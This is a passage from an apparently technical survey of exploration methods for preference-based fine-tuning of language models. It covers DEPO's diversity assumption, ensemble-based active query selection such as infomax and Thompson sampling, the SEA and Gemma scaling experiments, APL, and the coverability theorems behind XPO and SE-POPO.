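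Diversity can improve the rate by at most logarithmic factors, although Zhang, Tang and colleagues present $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ as an improvement on $d\sqrt T$, the rate without the condition. They require $z$ to have length at most 1, so the average squared differences in the $d$ directions add up to at most 1, and the smallest can't exceed $1/d$. At $\gamma = 1/d$, $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ equals $d\sqrt T$, and any smaller $\gamma$ makes it worse. With 512 features, $1/\gamma^2$ is at least 262,144, while the full recipe of Dong and colleagues collects no more than 60,000 comparisons.

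Sharpening lowers $\gamma$ further. When both draws are the same response, $z$ is zero, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$ times the share of pairs that differ. For the sharpened policy in the three-response example, that share was 18.2%. If that share were typical, the $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$ term would be at least 2.3 times its smallest possible value, and the $1/\gamma^2$ term at least 30 times its smallest possible value. Varied prompts help cover more directions, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues point out, but only if the policy still gives different responses to the same prompt.

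The condition also assumes much of what exploration is meant to achieve. It has to hold for every policy that training can reach, and the proof that $\Sigma$ grows in all directions uses the condition but not the bonus. If ordinary sampling met the condition, plain online DPO would cover every direction too.

Their measurements suggest that coverage is uneven in practice. In the pairs collected by DEPO, ten directions accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for online DPO. If the variation were spread evenly over all 512 directions, ten would account for 2%. The top 50 directions accounted for 72% for DEPO, leaving 28% for the other 462, which implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.0006 or less. At such values, ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound with diversity is larger than the one without it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also report an effective dimension, a measure of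 how many directions share the variation, of 81% of the maximum. This is incompatible with the 59% figure, which limits the effective dimension to at most 29 of 512, or 6%.

### Frozen features and what the labeller notices

The theory requires fixed features, which DEPO gets from a frozen model. If the features came from the current policy, those already in $\Sigma$ for past pairs would be out of date after each update, and correcting them would mean processing every past response again.

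But during training the policy may learn distinctions that the starting model barely represents. Two responses that differ only in these distinctions have a small $z$ and a small radius, so DEPO treats their reward gap as known. Averaging over tokens makes this more likely, because each token in a 500-token solution contributes only 1/500 of the average. A different final number may hardly change the features, even though the labeller's verdict depends on it.

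The opposite error is to explore differences that don't affect the labeller's preferences. This wastes labels only for a while, because the radius shrinks even when labels split evenly. In DEPO's main experiments the labeller is a reward model. If its output layer is linear, the reward is linear in the reward model's final hidden state, which would be a more natural feature vector than the starting model's average.

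Some evidence suggests that hidden states capture more than wording. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied coin-flip counts to a tree search over reasoning steps, using the policy's hidden states. In one mathematics problem, two branches that made the same substitution in different words received similar counts, while a branch with a different method was counted separately. They also show theoretically that if every inferior strategy has $m$ equivalent versions, counting each version separately eventually makes regret $m$ times as large as sharing counts between them. With the trained policy held fixed, replacing ordinary visit counts with coin-flip counts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points for one model and 2.7 for another. These tasks have checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that the same similarities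 matter for preferences.

Hidden states can also make bad text look new. Tuyls and colleagues found that their selection stopped helping when they generated answers at high temperature, and they suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct. Their weakest models gained nothing or did worse than with random selection. In preference training, a labeller would predictably reject incoherent text, so the model would learn little from the comparison despite its large radius. Length may have a similar effect. In COPO's last round with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answers grew about 5% longer, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have encouraged longer answers because they looked new.

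## Choosing which responses the labeller compares

An exploration bonus in the loss affects which responses the labeller compares only indirectly, by changing the policy that writes them. A more direct approach selects the pair to be labelled and keeps the loss unchanged. The policy writes many responses to each prompt instead of two, a reward model estimates how informative a label on each pair would be, and the labeller compares only the pair with the highest estimate. Generating the extra responses takes more computation but requires no extra labels.

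Even with a sharpened policy, drawing more responses gives more choice about which to compare. In the second section, the sharpened policy gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Two random draws differ 18% of the time, but sixteen draws include at least two different responses 81% of the time. The chance that C is available to compare rises from 2% to 15%. This is close to the largest possible gain, because drawing $n$ responses instead of two multiplies the chance of finding a rare one by at most $n/2$. A response that the policy gives once in a million samples will still almost never be drawn.

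### Epistemic neural networks

An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, with no indication of whether thousands of labels support it or none. An *epistemic neural network* takes an additional input $z$, the *epistemic index*, and outputs a reward $r(x,y \mid z)$. The variation in this reward across many values of $z$, drawn from a fixed distribution, measures the network's uncertainty.

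The simplest version is an ensemble, in which $z$ is the number of a member. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built one as follows:

1. Take the last-layer hidden state of a frozen language model as the input.
2. Attach ten small networks, each with its own random weights, so that training starts from ten different reward functions.
3. Train every network on the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty for moving away from its initial weights.

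Training on the labels makes the ten networks agree on responses similar to those already compared, while the penalty preserves their initial disagreement on other responses. Larger ensembles worked better up to about ten networks, beyond which the improvement was marginal.

Testing such an estimate of uncertainty requires predictions of several related labels at once, because models with different uncertainty can make the same prediction for a single label. Suppose one model assigns equal probability to the first response winning 20% of the time and winning 80% of the time, while another assigns all its probability to 50%. Both predict a 50% chance that the first response wins the next comparison. But the first model predicts a 68% chance that two labels on the same pair agree, while the second predicts 50%. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore scored predictions of several related labels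 together. Their ensemble did much better than an ordinary reward model on this test, although the two were about equally good at predicting single labels.

### From uncertainty to a pair

The rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues call *infomax* picks the pair on which the members disagree most about the winner. Let $g_z$ be the reward gap according to member $z$, and $p$ the typical predicted chance that the first response wins. When the disagreement is small,

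$$\operatorname{Var}_z\big[\sigma(g_z)\big] \approx \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\, \operatorname{Var}_z\big[g_z\big]$$

The variance is low if every member predicts that the same response will win easily, or if every member predicts an even contest. The rule therefore avoids comparisons whose outcome is either predictable or random.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, uses the uncertainty differently. Where an optimistic algorithm acts on the most favourable plausible estimate, this one acts on a random plausible estimate:

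1. Draw one reward function at random, in proportion to how plausible the data make it. With an ensemble, this means picking a member.
2. Choose the response that this function rates highest, as if the function were correct.
3. Obtain a label, update all the members, and draw again for the next prompt.

Thompson sampling tries an uncertain response with roughly the probability that it is the best, and explores less as the ensemble members come to agree. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an early version for language models, in which one model drawn from an ensemble writes both responses. *Double Thompson sampling* makes a separate draw for each response and repeats the second draw until the two responses differ.

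The two rules can disagree sharply. Suppose the policy has written four responses, K, L, M and N, and an ensemble of four members estimates these rewards:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| M | −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| N | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Infomax compares M with N. Two members give M an 88% chance of winning and the other two give it 12%, so the variance is 0.145, against 0.034 for K and L. But every member rates M and N below both K and L, so the label can't help identify the best response to this prompt. Double Thompson sampling always compares K with L, because members 1 and 2 rate K highest and members 3 and 4 rate L highest.

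The better rule also depends on who gives the labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish two situations. If the labellers are users of a live product, both responses have to be good, which favours double Thompson sampling. If they are paid annotators, a poor response does no harm, and the aim is to get the best final policy from the fewest labels. For that case, Liu and colleagues choose the first response by Thompson sampling, and then the response whose predicted outcome against the first has the highest variance. In the example, this rule also compares K with L.

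### First results

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these rules without training the policy. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 candidates, and the rule under test selected two. The labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro, and they sampled each label from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. To measure progress, they took the response that the learned reward model scored highest among 100 new candidates and compared it with a single response from Gemini Nano.

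Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting informative comparisons even when the information did not help to find good responses, as in the comparison of M with N.

Avoiding predictable comparisons can explain little of the saving. According to the appendix, two labels for the same query agreed about 62% of the time on average, which means that $p(1-p)$ averaged 0.19. Its maximum is 0.25, when the labeller is equally likely to prefer either response, so choosing closer comparisons could have made each label at most about 30% more informative. There was more to gain from comparing better responses, because the reward model has to pick the best of 100 responses in the final test, while passive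 sampling mostly compares ordinary ones.

*Boltzmann exploration* gets some of this benefit without measuring uncertainty. It uses a single reward model and tends to pick two responses that the model rates highly. It did better than passive sampling but much worse than double Thompson sampling. In one example, the labeller preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, and both methods at some point rated the other response higher. The confidence interval from double Thompson sampling's ensemble still included the correct answer, and the method recovered with more labels, while Boltzmann exploration did not.

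A fixed policy avoids sharpening, so these results show only that selection helps when the candidates stay varied. Fixing the policy also limits final performance. Liu and colleagues ran a similar method with a fixed policy, and performance stopped improving once the reward model converged, because the policy never produced better candidates.

Their own method, Sample-Efficient Alignment (SEA), also trains the policy, updating it and the ensemble after each batch. They tested SEA on three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model as the labeller. SEA needed two to five times fewer labels than ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rates, and it ended with a higher win rate at all three sizes.

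Part of this gain comes from extra training data rather than better queries. In some updates, a randomly chosen ensemble member labels the responses, which trains the policy without using the outside labeller. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects using the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. When the learned reward model chose the final responses, choosing queries actively beat choosing them passively, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the result further.

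Liu and colleagues also compared the selection rules. Double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during training and pure variance the worst. However, pure variance produced a better final policy than double Thompson sampling, and the combined rule for paid annotators produced the best of the three. The good result for pure variance differs from what Dwaracherla and colleagues found over long runs, probably because SEA draws its candidates from a policy that improves, so fewer of them are as poor as M and N. Liu and colleagues add that double Thompson sampling often pairs two similarly good responses, which gives the policy a weaker training signal.

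### A test with a nine-billion-parameter model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest gain so far. The work is from Google DeepMind, and three of its eight authors also worked on the 2024 paper. The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The labeller is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and its labels are again random draws from Bradley-Terry probabilities. Training uses 200,000 prompts, each labelled once, on topics including writing, coding, mathematics and summarization. Another 1,000 prompts are used for tuning and 1,000 for evaluation.

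The experiment has four arms:

| Arm | Responses the labeller compares | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | two samples from the starting model | the reward model first, then the policy, after all labels are in |
| Periodic | two samples from the latest policy | both restart from their initial weights after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | a random two of sixteen samples from the current policy | both after every 64 labels |
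| Information-directed | the pair with the highest variance among the same sixteen | both after every 64 labels, along with the ensemble |

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 ensemble members predict the chance that the first response wins, and the pair whose predictions have the largest variance goes to the labeller. Each member is the sum of two small networks, one of which keeps its random initial weights for the whole run. These frozen networks make the members disagree on unfamiliar responses. The uncertainty components increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

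None of the arms uses DPO. The policy learns from the reward model by policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the update pushes the log-probability of $y$ with the weight

$$\hat p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own past weights, not to a fixed reference policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried several methods that update the policy directly from the labels. These improved somewhat on offline training but were not competitive with the online arm.

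Without the constant $\epsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, the win rate of the online method rose for a while and then fell steeply. A lower learning rate only delayed the fall, and going back to an earlier checkpoint meant giving up further progress. Each pair enters the update in both orders, so without the nudge the two responses get equal and opposite pushes. With it, the pair as a whole gets a small upward push. XPO's bonus instead lowers the probability of responses it has sampled. So no term in this algorithm's loss encourages exploration, and all of its exploration comes from the choice of query. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge helps but don't explain why. A uniform push would cancel when averaged over random samples from the policy, because probabilities sum to one, so the effect must depend on finite batches or on how the algorithm selects its pairs.

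With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed arm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold gain combines the benefits of exploration and online learning. Comparing the information-directed arm with the online arm separates the two, because the online arm draws the same sixteen responses and differs mainly in sending a random pair to the labeller. Asghari and colleagues' plot shows a lower win rate for the online arm, but they give a ratio of labels only for the comparison with offline training. They say earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold gains. If exploration contributed that much here, the other changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five.

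Besides using fresh samples, the online arms also do more policy training per label. For every 64 labels, they compute policy gradients on 512 ordered pairs, many of them the best and worst of sixteen responses according to the reward model. The offline arm uses 128, all from random samples. A stronger offline baseline might therefore have narrowed the gap, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two online arms.

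The win rate is the average probability that the same simulated labeller prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's. The results therefore show how quickly each method learns this labeller's preferences, not how people would judge the policies.

One prompt shows which pairs the variance rule selects. It quotes a remark that about a fifth of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers, and asks whether the sentiment is negative or positive. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would reveal at most a slight wording preference, while a label on the second would show whether the labeller accepts an answer that wasn't one of the two options.

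Asghari and colleagues generated this example with the ensemble's initial weights, before training it on any labels. At that stage, the members disagree only because random networks respond differently to different hidden states. The example therefore shows that the hidden states separate meaning from wording, but not that the method tracks what the ensemble learns from labels.

### The thousandfold projection

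The abstract also gives a much larger figure, according to which one million labels with exploration should match one billion labels offline. No one has run either experiment. The figure comes from fitting a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels in each arm,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extending both curves. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining shortfall shrinks. If the offline arm has an exponent of $b'$, setting the two win rates equal shows that the gain in data efficiency grows in proportion to

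$$n^{\,b/b' - 1}$$

Under this formula, the gain grows without limit whenever the exploring arm has the larger exponent. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b/b'$ must be about 2.2. The gain at a million labels is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold gain, it would be about 230 with a ratio of 1.8 and about 3,500 with a ratio of 2.5.

The extrapolation is also much longer for the offline arm than for the exploring arm. With one label for each of 200,000 training prompts, the exploring arm's curve has to hold for at least five times as many labels as the data cover, and the offline arm's curve for 5,000 times as many. Both fits assume that the win rate approaches 100%, but every method in the 2024 experiments levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. If the exploring arm levels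 off first, the gain will be smaller than projected. If the offline arm levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels will match the exploring arm, and the ratio will have no meaning. The measured tenfold gain doesn't depend on these assumptions.

### Simpler ways to get contrasting pairs

The most common alternative to an ensemble is to compare the best of $n$ samples with the worst, as Dong and colleagues did. This needs a labeller that can easily score every sample, such as a reward model. A person who could only compare two responses at a time, but did so consistently, would need ten comparisons to find the best and worst of eight responses, and only one pair would be added to the training data.

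The selected pair also has a predictable winner. If the rewards of the samples follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap is 1.1 between two random responses, 2.8 between the best and worst of eight, and 3.5 between the best and worst of sixteen. At these gaps, a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers the better response 76%, 95% and 97% of the time. A label on the best and worst responses therefore adds little information to the scores, but it gives the policy a clear direction. Asghari and colleagues use separate pairs to gain information and to direct the policy, whereas DPO has to use one pair for both. Their labeller sees the pair with the most uncertain result, and the policy also trains on the best and worst of sixteen, which the reward model labels without using the labeller.

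Raising the sampling temperature is simpler still. For the sharpened policy above, a temperature of 2 would change the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Two draws would then differ 45% of the time instead of 18%. But language models apply the temperature to each token, not to whole responses. Suppose that at each step the model chooses between a good token and a bad one, and the bad one has a probability of 0.1%. At temperature 1, about 61% of 500-token responses contain no bad tokens. At temperature 2, the bad token's probability rises to about 3%, and almost no 500-token responses avoid it. Asghari and colleagues limit this problem by sampling only from the five most probable tokens at each step.

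A third option is to draw the two responses from different mixtures of the policy and the reference policy. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how the sampler affects the speed of gradient descent on the DPO loss. Let $g$ be the gap in implicit reward for a pair, $g^*$ the true gap, and $p = \sigma(g)$. Near the solution, the pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

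$$\sigma(g^*) - \sigma(g) \approx p(1-p)\,(g^* - g)$$

An error in a lopsided pair thus produces a weak gradient and takes longer to correct. To compensate, Shi and colleagues combine two kinds of pairs. One kind consists of two responses drawn uniformly at random. In the other, one response comes from a sampler weighted by $e^{\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and its opponent from a sampler weighted by $e^{-\hat r}$. With their coefficients, the total weight on a pair is

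$$2 + e^{g} + e^{-g} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

which exactly cancels the factor that weakened the gradient.

With uniform sampling alone, the error in every gap falls at least as fast as $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps, and a three-response example shows that it can't in general fall faster than geometrically. With the mixed sampler, each step roughly squares the error. Ignoring constants, squaring reduces an error of 0.1 to below one in a million in three steps, while multiplying by 0.588 takes 22.

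The mixed sampler tends to select lopsided pairs, while the Fisher information formula gives higher values to close ones. Shi and colleagues measure how many steps the optimizer takes, at first assuming exact gradients, as if every pair had an unlimited number of labels, whereas Fisher information measures how much can be learned from a limited number of noisy labels. When Shi and colleagues add noise to the gradients, the guarantee weakens to geometric convergence down to the noise level.

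Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, so the practical version adjusts the token scores (logits) used in sampling. This version improved on ordinary DPO by over 7.4% on the safety dataset Safe-RLHF and by 5.4% on a set of general prompts. Ordinary DPO learns from responses collected in advance, so part of these gains may come from sampling online rather than from the adjusted scores.

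### Active selection for DPO

Choosing what to label is an old problem in statistics and machine learning called *active learning*. Zhao and Jun, whose criterion the second section described, count Mehta and colleagues (2023) among the first to apply it formally to preference labels for language models. Mehta and colleagues' method, according to Liu and colleagues, uses upper confidence bounds, like the textbook rule in the previous section, and trains only a reward model, on responses from a fixed source.

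DPO has no separate reward model to build an ensemble on. *ActiveDPO* (2025) instead measures uncertainty with the policy's own gradients. It selects the prompt and pair with the largest value of

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

up to a scale factor, where $V$ summarizes the pairs chosen so far. This is the confidence radius of the previous section, with the gradient of the implicit reward in place of fixed features. Two responses are far apart if learning about one would change the parameters differently from learning about the other. Because these features change with the policy, they avoid one weakness of DEPO's frozen hidden states, but the entries in $V$ go out of date and each candidate needs a gradient over the parameters.

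Zhao and Jun's method has a guarantee that adapts to the difficulty of the particular set of pairs, which earlier guarantees don't. The guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible when the reward gaps are bounded. Zhao and Jun also report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets. But the number of labels needed to determine which response in a pair is better grows with the inverse square of the reward gap, so a pair with a gap of 0.01 needs 10,000 times as many labels as one with a gap of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.01 makes the better response only about 10% more probable under the optimal policy. A method that has to determine the better response in every pair can therefore use most of its labels on pairs that would barely improve the policy. Zhao and Jun's method also chooses from an existing pool of pairs, so it can't find responses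 outside that pool.

### When random selection does as well

Active Preference Learning (APL; Muldrew et al., 2024) is a heuristic for DPO that needs less computation. It first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the lowest average log-probability. Among the responses to those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, so the labeller compares the best and worst responses according to the policy itself.

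In DPO, selecting pairs with large gaps in implicit reward speeds up learning only if the policy is often confidently wrong, because a label that the policy already predicts with confidence barely changes the policy. If the predictions are accurate and the favoured response wins with probability $p$, the average weight on a pair's gradient is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.035 for a gap of 4.

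In Liu and colleagues' comparison, APL saved many labels with the one-billion-parameter model. The advantage shrank with model size, and at 6.9 billion parameters APL performed almost the same as ordinary online DPO. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the labeller, APL learned faster at first and then fell behind.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL more broadly, using online DPO to train four open models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labellers ranged from a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa) to several versions of GPT-5. Random selection drew from the same kind of candidate pool and used the same number of labels. APL had no consistent advantage over random selection in win rate. With the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was not statistically significant when a strong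 reward model was the labeller, and APL did worse when GPT-5-mini was the labeller. Each cycle of queries and updates also took about 20 times as long with APL as with random selection.

APL did help in one fragile case. Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training, which Oh and colleagues detected as a drop in its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs:

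| Labeller | Random selection | APL |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The large standard deviations mean that some of the random runs collapsed while others did not. The difference was far smaller with the other models.

Oh and colleagues attribute the null result to the strength of modern pretrained models. They argue that samples from the current policy are already informative, so it is hard to improve on a random pair. The explanation may instead be specific to their experiments, where training sometimes improved the model too little for any selection rule to show much advantage. With the strong reward model as labeller, both methods won only about 50–60% of comparisons with the starting model.

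Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, as they acknowledge, and it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Entropy is high for any prompt that allows many different answers, such as a request for a poem, and further labels don't lower it. The gap in implicit reward comes from a single estimate, like the reward in Boltzmann exploration, so it doesn't indicate whether any labels support that estimate. In experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, the methods that clearly beat random selection both used ensembles. Oh and colleagues did not test an ensemble, and the positive results relied on simulated labellers. It is therefore not known whether ensembles would save labels in the settings where APL saved none, or with human labellers.

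## What the theorems guarantee and assume

A theorem applies to every problem that meets its conditions, not just the few models and labellers covered by experiments like these. But it is useful for language models only if they roughly meet those conditions and the constants in the bound aren't enormous.

### Coverability and coverage by the reference policy

The number of labels that exploration needs depends on how much the candidate policies differ from one another. Xie and colleagues measure this with *coverability*. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can produce. For a single prompt,

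$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{y}\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

where $\mu$ is any one distribution over responses. If the coefficient is 10, some distribution gives every response at least a tenth of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. The algorithm doesn't have to know this distribution, which matters only in the proof.

The minimum has a simple form. For the ratio to stay below $C$, $C\mu(y)$ must be at least the highest probability that any candidate gives to $y$. Adding this up over all responses gives

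$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sum_y \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \pi(y)$$

and with many prompts the coefficient is the average of this sum over prompts.

Coverage by the reference policy uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the best $\mu$. For the optimal policy it is

$$C_{\text{ref}} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

which is roughly the number of reference samples it takes to see a good response by chance. Proposition 2.1, with its two responses and two candidate policies, shows how far apart the two measures can be:

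| KL weight $\beta$ | Coverability | Coverage by the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.92 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 518 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | about 268,000 |

With two responses, coverability can't exceed 2, whereas $C_{\text{ref}}$ grows as $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. Online DPO's wait in that example is half of $C_{\text{ref}}$.

Coverability can be large, however. If for every response there is a candidate policy that always gives it, coverability equals the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. A network flexible enough to learn any answer to any prompt would come close to this worst case. Xie and colleagues expect much lower values when the candidate policies resemble one another or stay fairly random. They also prove a more general theorem, whose bounds are polynomial in the number of features when rewards are linear in known features.

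### XPO's theorem and its proof

After $T$ rounds with one label each, and with a suitable bonus weight, the best policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO has produced satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest implicit reward, in absolute value, that any candidate gives to a response. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels. Neither $C_{\text{ref}}$ nor $e^{1/\beta}$ appears in the bound, so it still holds when the reference policy almost never gives a good response. Because $\beta$ can shrink as $T$ grows, the theorem also gives a guarantee for the reward without the KL penalty.

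The proof has four steps:

1. *Decomposition.* The identity from the third section splits the shortfall of the round-$t$ policy into two parts. One is the optimism gap $G_t = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log \pi_t - \log \pi^*]$. The other, $E_t$, is the error of the implicit reward on new pairs, with one response from $\pi_t$ and one from the reference policy.
2. *Optimism.* Let $M_t$ be the mean squared error on past pairs. The optimal policy has no gap and no error, so it scores zero on $G_t + (\beta/\alpha) M_t$. XPO's loss is an estimate of this quantity from samples, so the policy that minimizes the loss scores little more than zero.
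3. *Coverage.* The fit controls $M_t$, but the decomposition contains $E_t$. A policy can predict past pairs well and new ones badly only if it has moved to responses that earlier policies rarely gave, and coverability limits how often this can happen. Averaged over rounds, $E_t$ is at most about $(\alpha/\beta)\,C_{\text{cov}} + (\beta/\alpha) M_t$.
4. *Concentration.* With $t$ labels, the sampling error in step 2 is about $(\beta/\alpha)\log|\Pi|/t$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/t}$.

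Adding these up, and leaving out logarithms of $T$ and factors that depend on the reward range, the average shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\, C_{\text{cov}} + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

The first term accounts for optimistic guesses that turn out wrong, and it grows with the bonus weight $\alpha$. The second shrinks as the weight rises and becomes infinite at $\alpha = 0$, so the proof gives no guarantee for passive exploration. The best balance is at $\alpha = \beta\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/(C_{\text{cov}}T)}$, which gives the square root in the theorem. This weight is hard to set in practice because nobody knows the coverability of a real language model.

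### What a real training run would have to satisfy

Besides Bradley-Terry labels, the theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy. Xie and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since no method can output a policy that its model can't represent. A larger class is more likely to contain the optimal policy, but it also has a larger $\log|\Pi|$. An 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion, and the bound is uninformative until the number of labels exceeds that. Counting settings overstates how varied the policies are, a problem that most learning theory has with neural networks. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how the number of labels grows than for predicting that number.

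The theorem also assumes the limit on $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ from the third section, which here equals $V_{\max}/\beta$. For log-linear policies, $V_{\max}$ should be no larger than about $R_{\max}$. The clipping in the XPO experiments corresponds to a $V_{\max}$ of 50. The number of labels grows with the square of $V_{\max}$.

Every round also has to end with the exact minimum of a loss that isn't convex, which gradient descent may not find.

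Finally, the analysis assumes the policy is refit after every label, while published runs use three large rounds. Xie and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer rounds, but the coverage step requires a minimum number of rounds. Suppose 100 responses are equally unfamiliar and each optimistic policy favors one of them. Each round then tests only one response, whether it collects one label or 20,000, so ruling out 99 wrong responses takes 99 rounds. The theorem therefore can't explain the results of a three-round run unless coverability is very low.

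### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 at $R_{\max} = 5$. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of labels, this factor multiplies the number of labels needed by its square, about 485 million. A range of 5 is not unusual, since it means that the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, as a correct answer might beat a wrong one.

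Xie and colleagues regard the exponential as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the choice of opponent. Labels reveal win probabilities, and the proofs convert errors in these probabilities into errors in reward:

$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{error in win probability}}{p(1-p)}$$

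When one response's probability of winning, $p$, is nearly 1, $p(1-p)$ is tiny, so a small error in $p$ corresponds to a large error in reward. XPO compares each new response with one from the reference policy, which becomes a weak opponent as training succeeds. There is a good reason for this choice, as discussed in the third section: two responses from the same optimistic policy may be identical. But if the reference response always loses, these comparisons can't distinguish a good answer from a better one.

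Suppose a new response's reward is either 4 or 5 higher than the reference response's. The new response then wins 98.2% or 99.3% of comparisons with the reference, and about 140 labels are needed before the difference between these two rates is as large as the standard error of the measured win rate. A direct comparison of two responses whose rewards differ by 1 reaches the same precision after 5 labels.

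Large reward gaps do increase the number of labels needed, but by much less than the theorem's factor. A label on a pair with a gap of 5 carries 1/38 as much Fisher information as a label on a tie, and this disparity grows as $e^{R_{\max}}$. The theorem's label count grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$, so much of the factor of 485 million at $R_{\max} = 5$ probably comes from the method of proof.

### Replacing the opponent in stages

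Chen and colleagues' algorithm is called Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO). Instead of reward regret, its inner loop, POPO, controls *preference regret*, the measure that also appears in DEPO's bound:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( P(\pi^* \succ \pi_{\text{sam}}) - P(\pi_t \succ \pi_{\text{sam}}) \Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is a fixed sampler that supplies the opponent, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest reward, ignoring the KL penalty. Each round of POPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, gets a label, and refits the policy with the DPO loss minus the bonus

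$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y) - \hat r_\pi(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

which is DEPO's bonus without the confidence radius. It uses only differences in reward, so the cancellation that Li and colleagues found doesn't arise.

Low preference regret doesn't guarantee high reward if the sampler is weak. Chen and colleagues prove that if $y$ is at most 1 better than the sampler's response $y'$, and $y^*$ is the best response, then

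$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(y) \le 20\,R_{\max}\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The conversion then costs a factor proportional to $R_{\max}$ instead of an exponential one. To get a sampler that is good enough, SE-POPO works in stages:

1. Use the reference policy as the sampler and run POPO for $T$ rounds.
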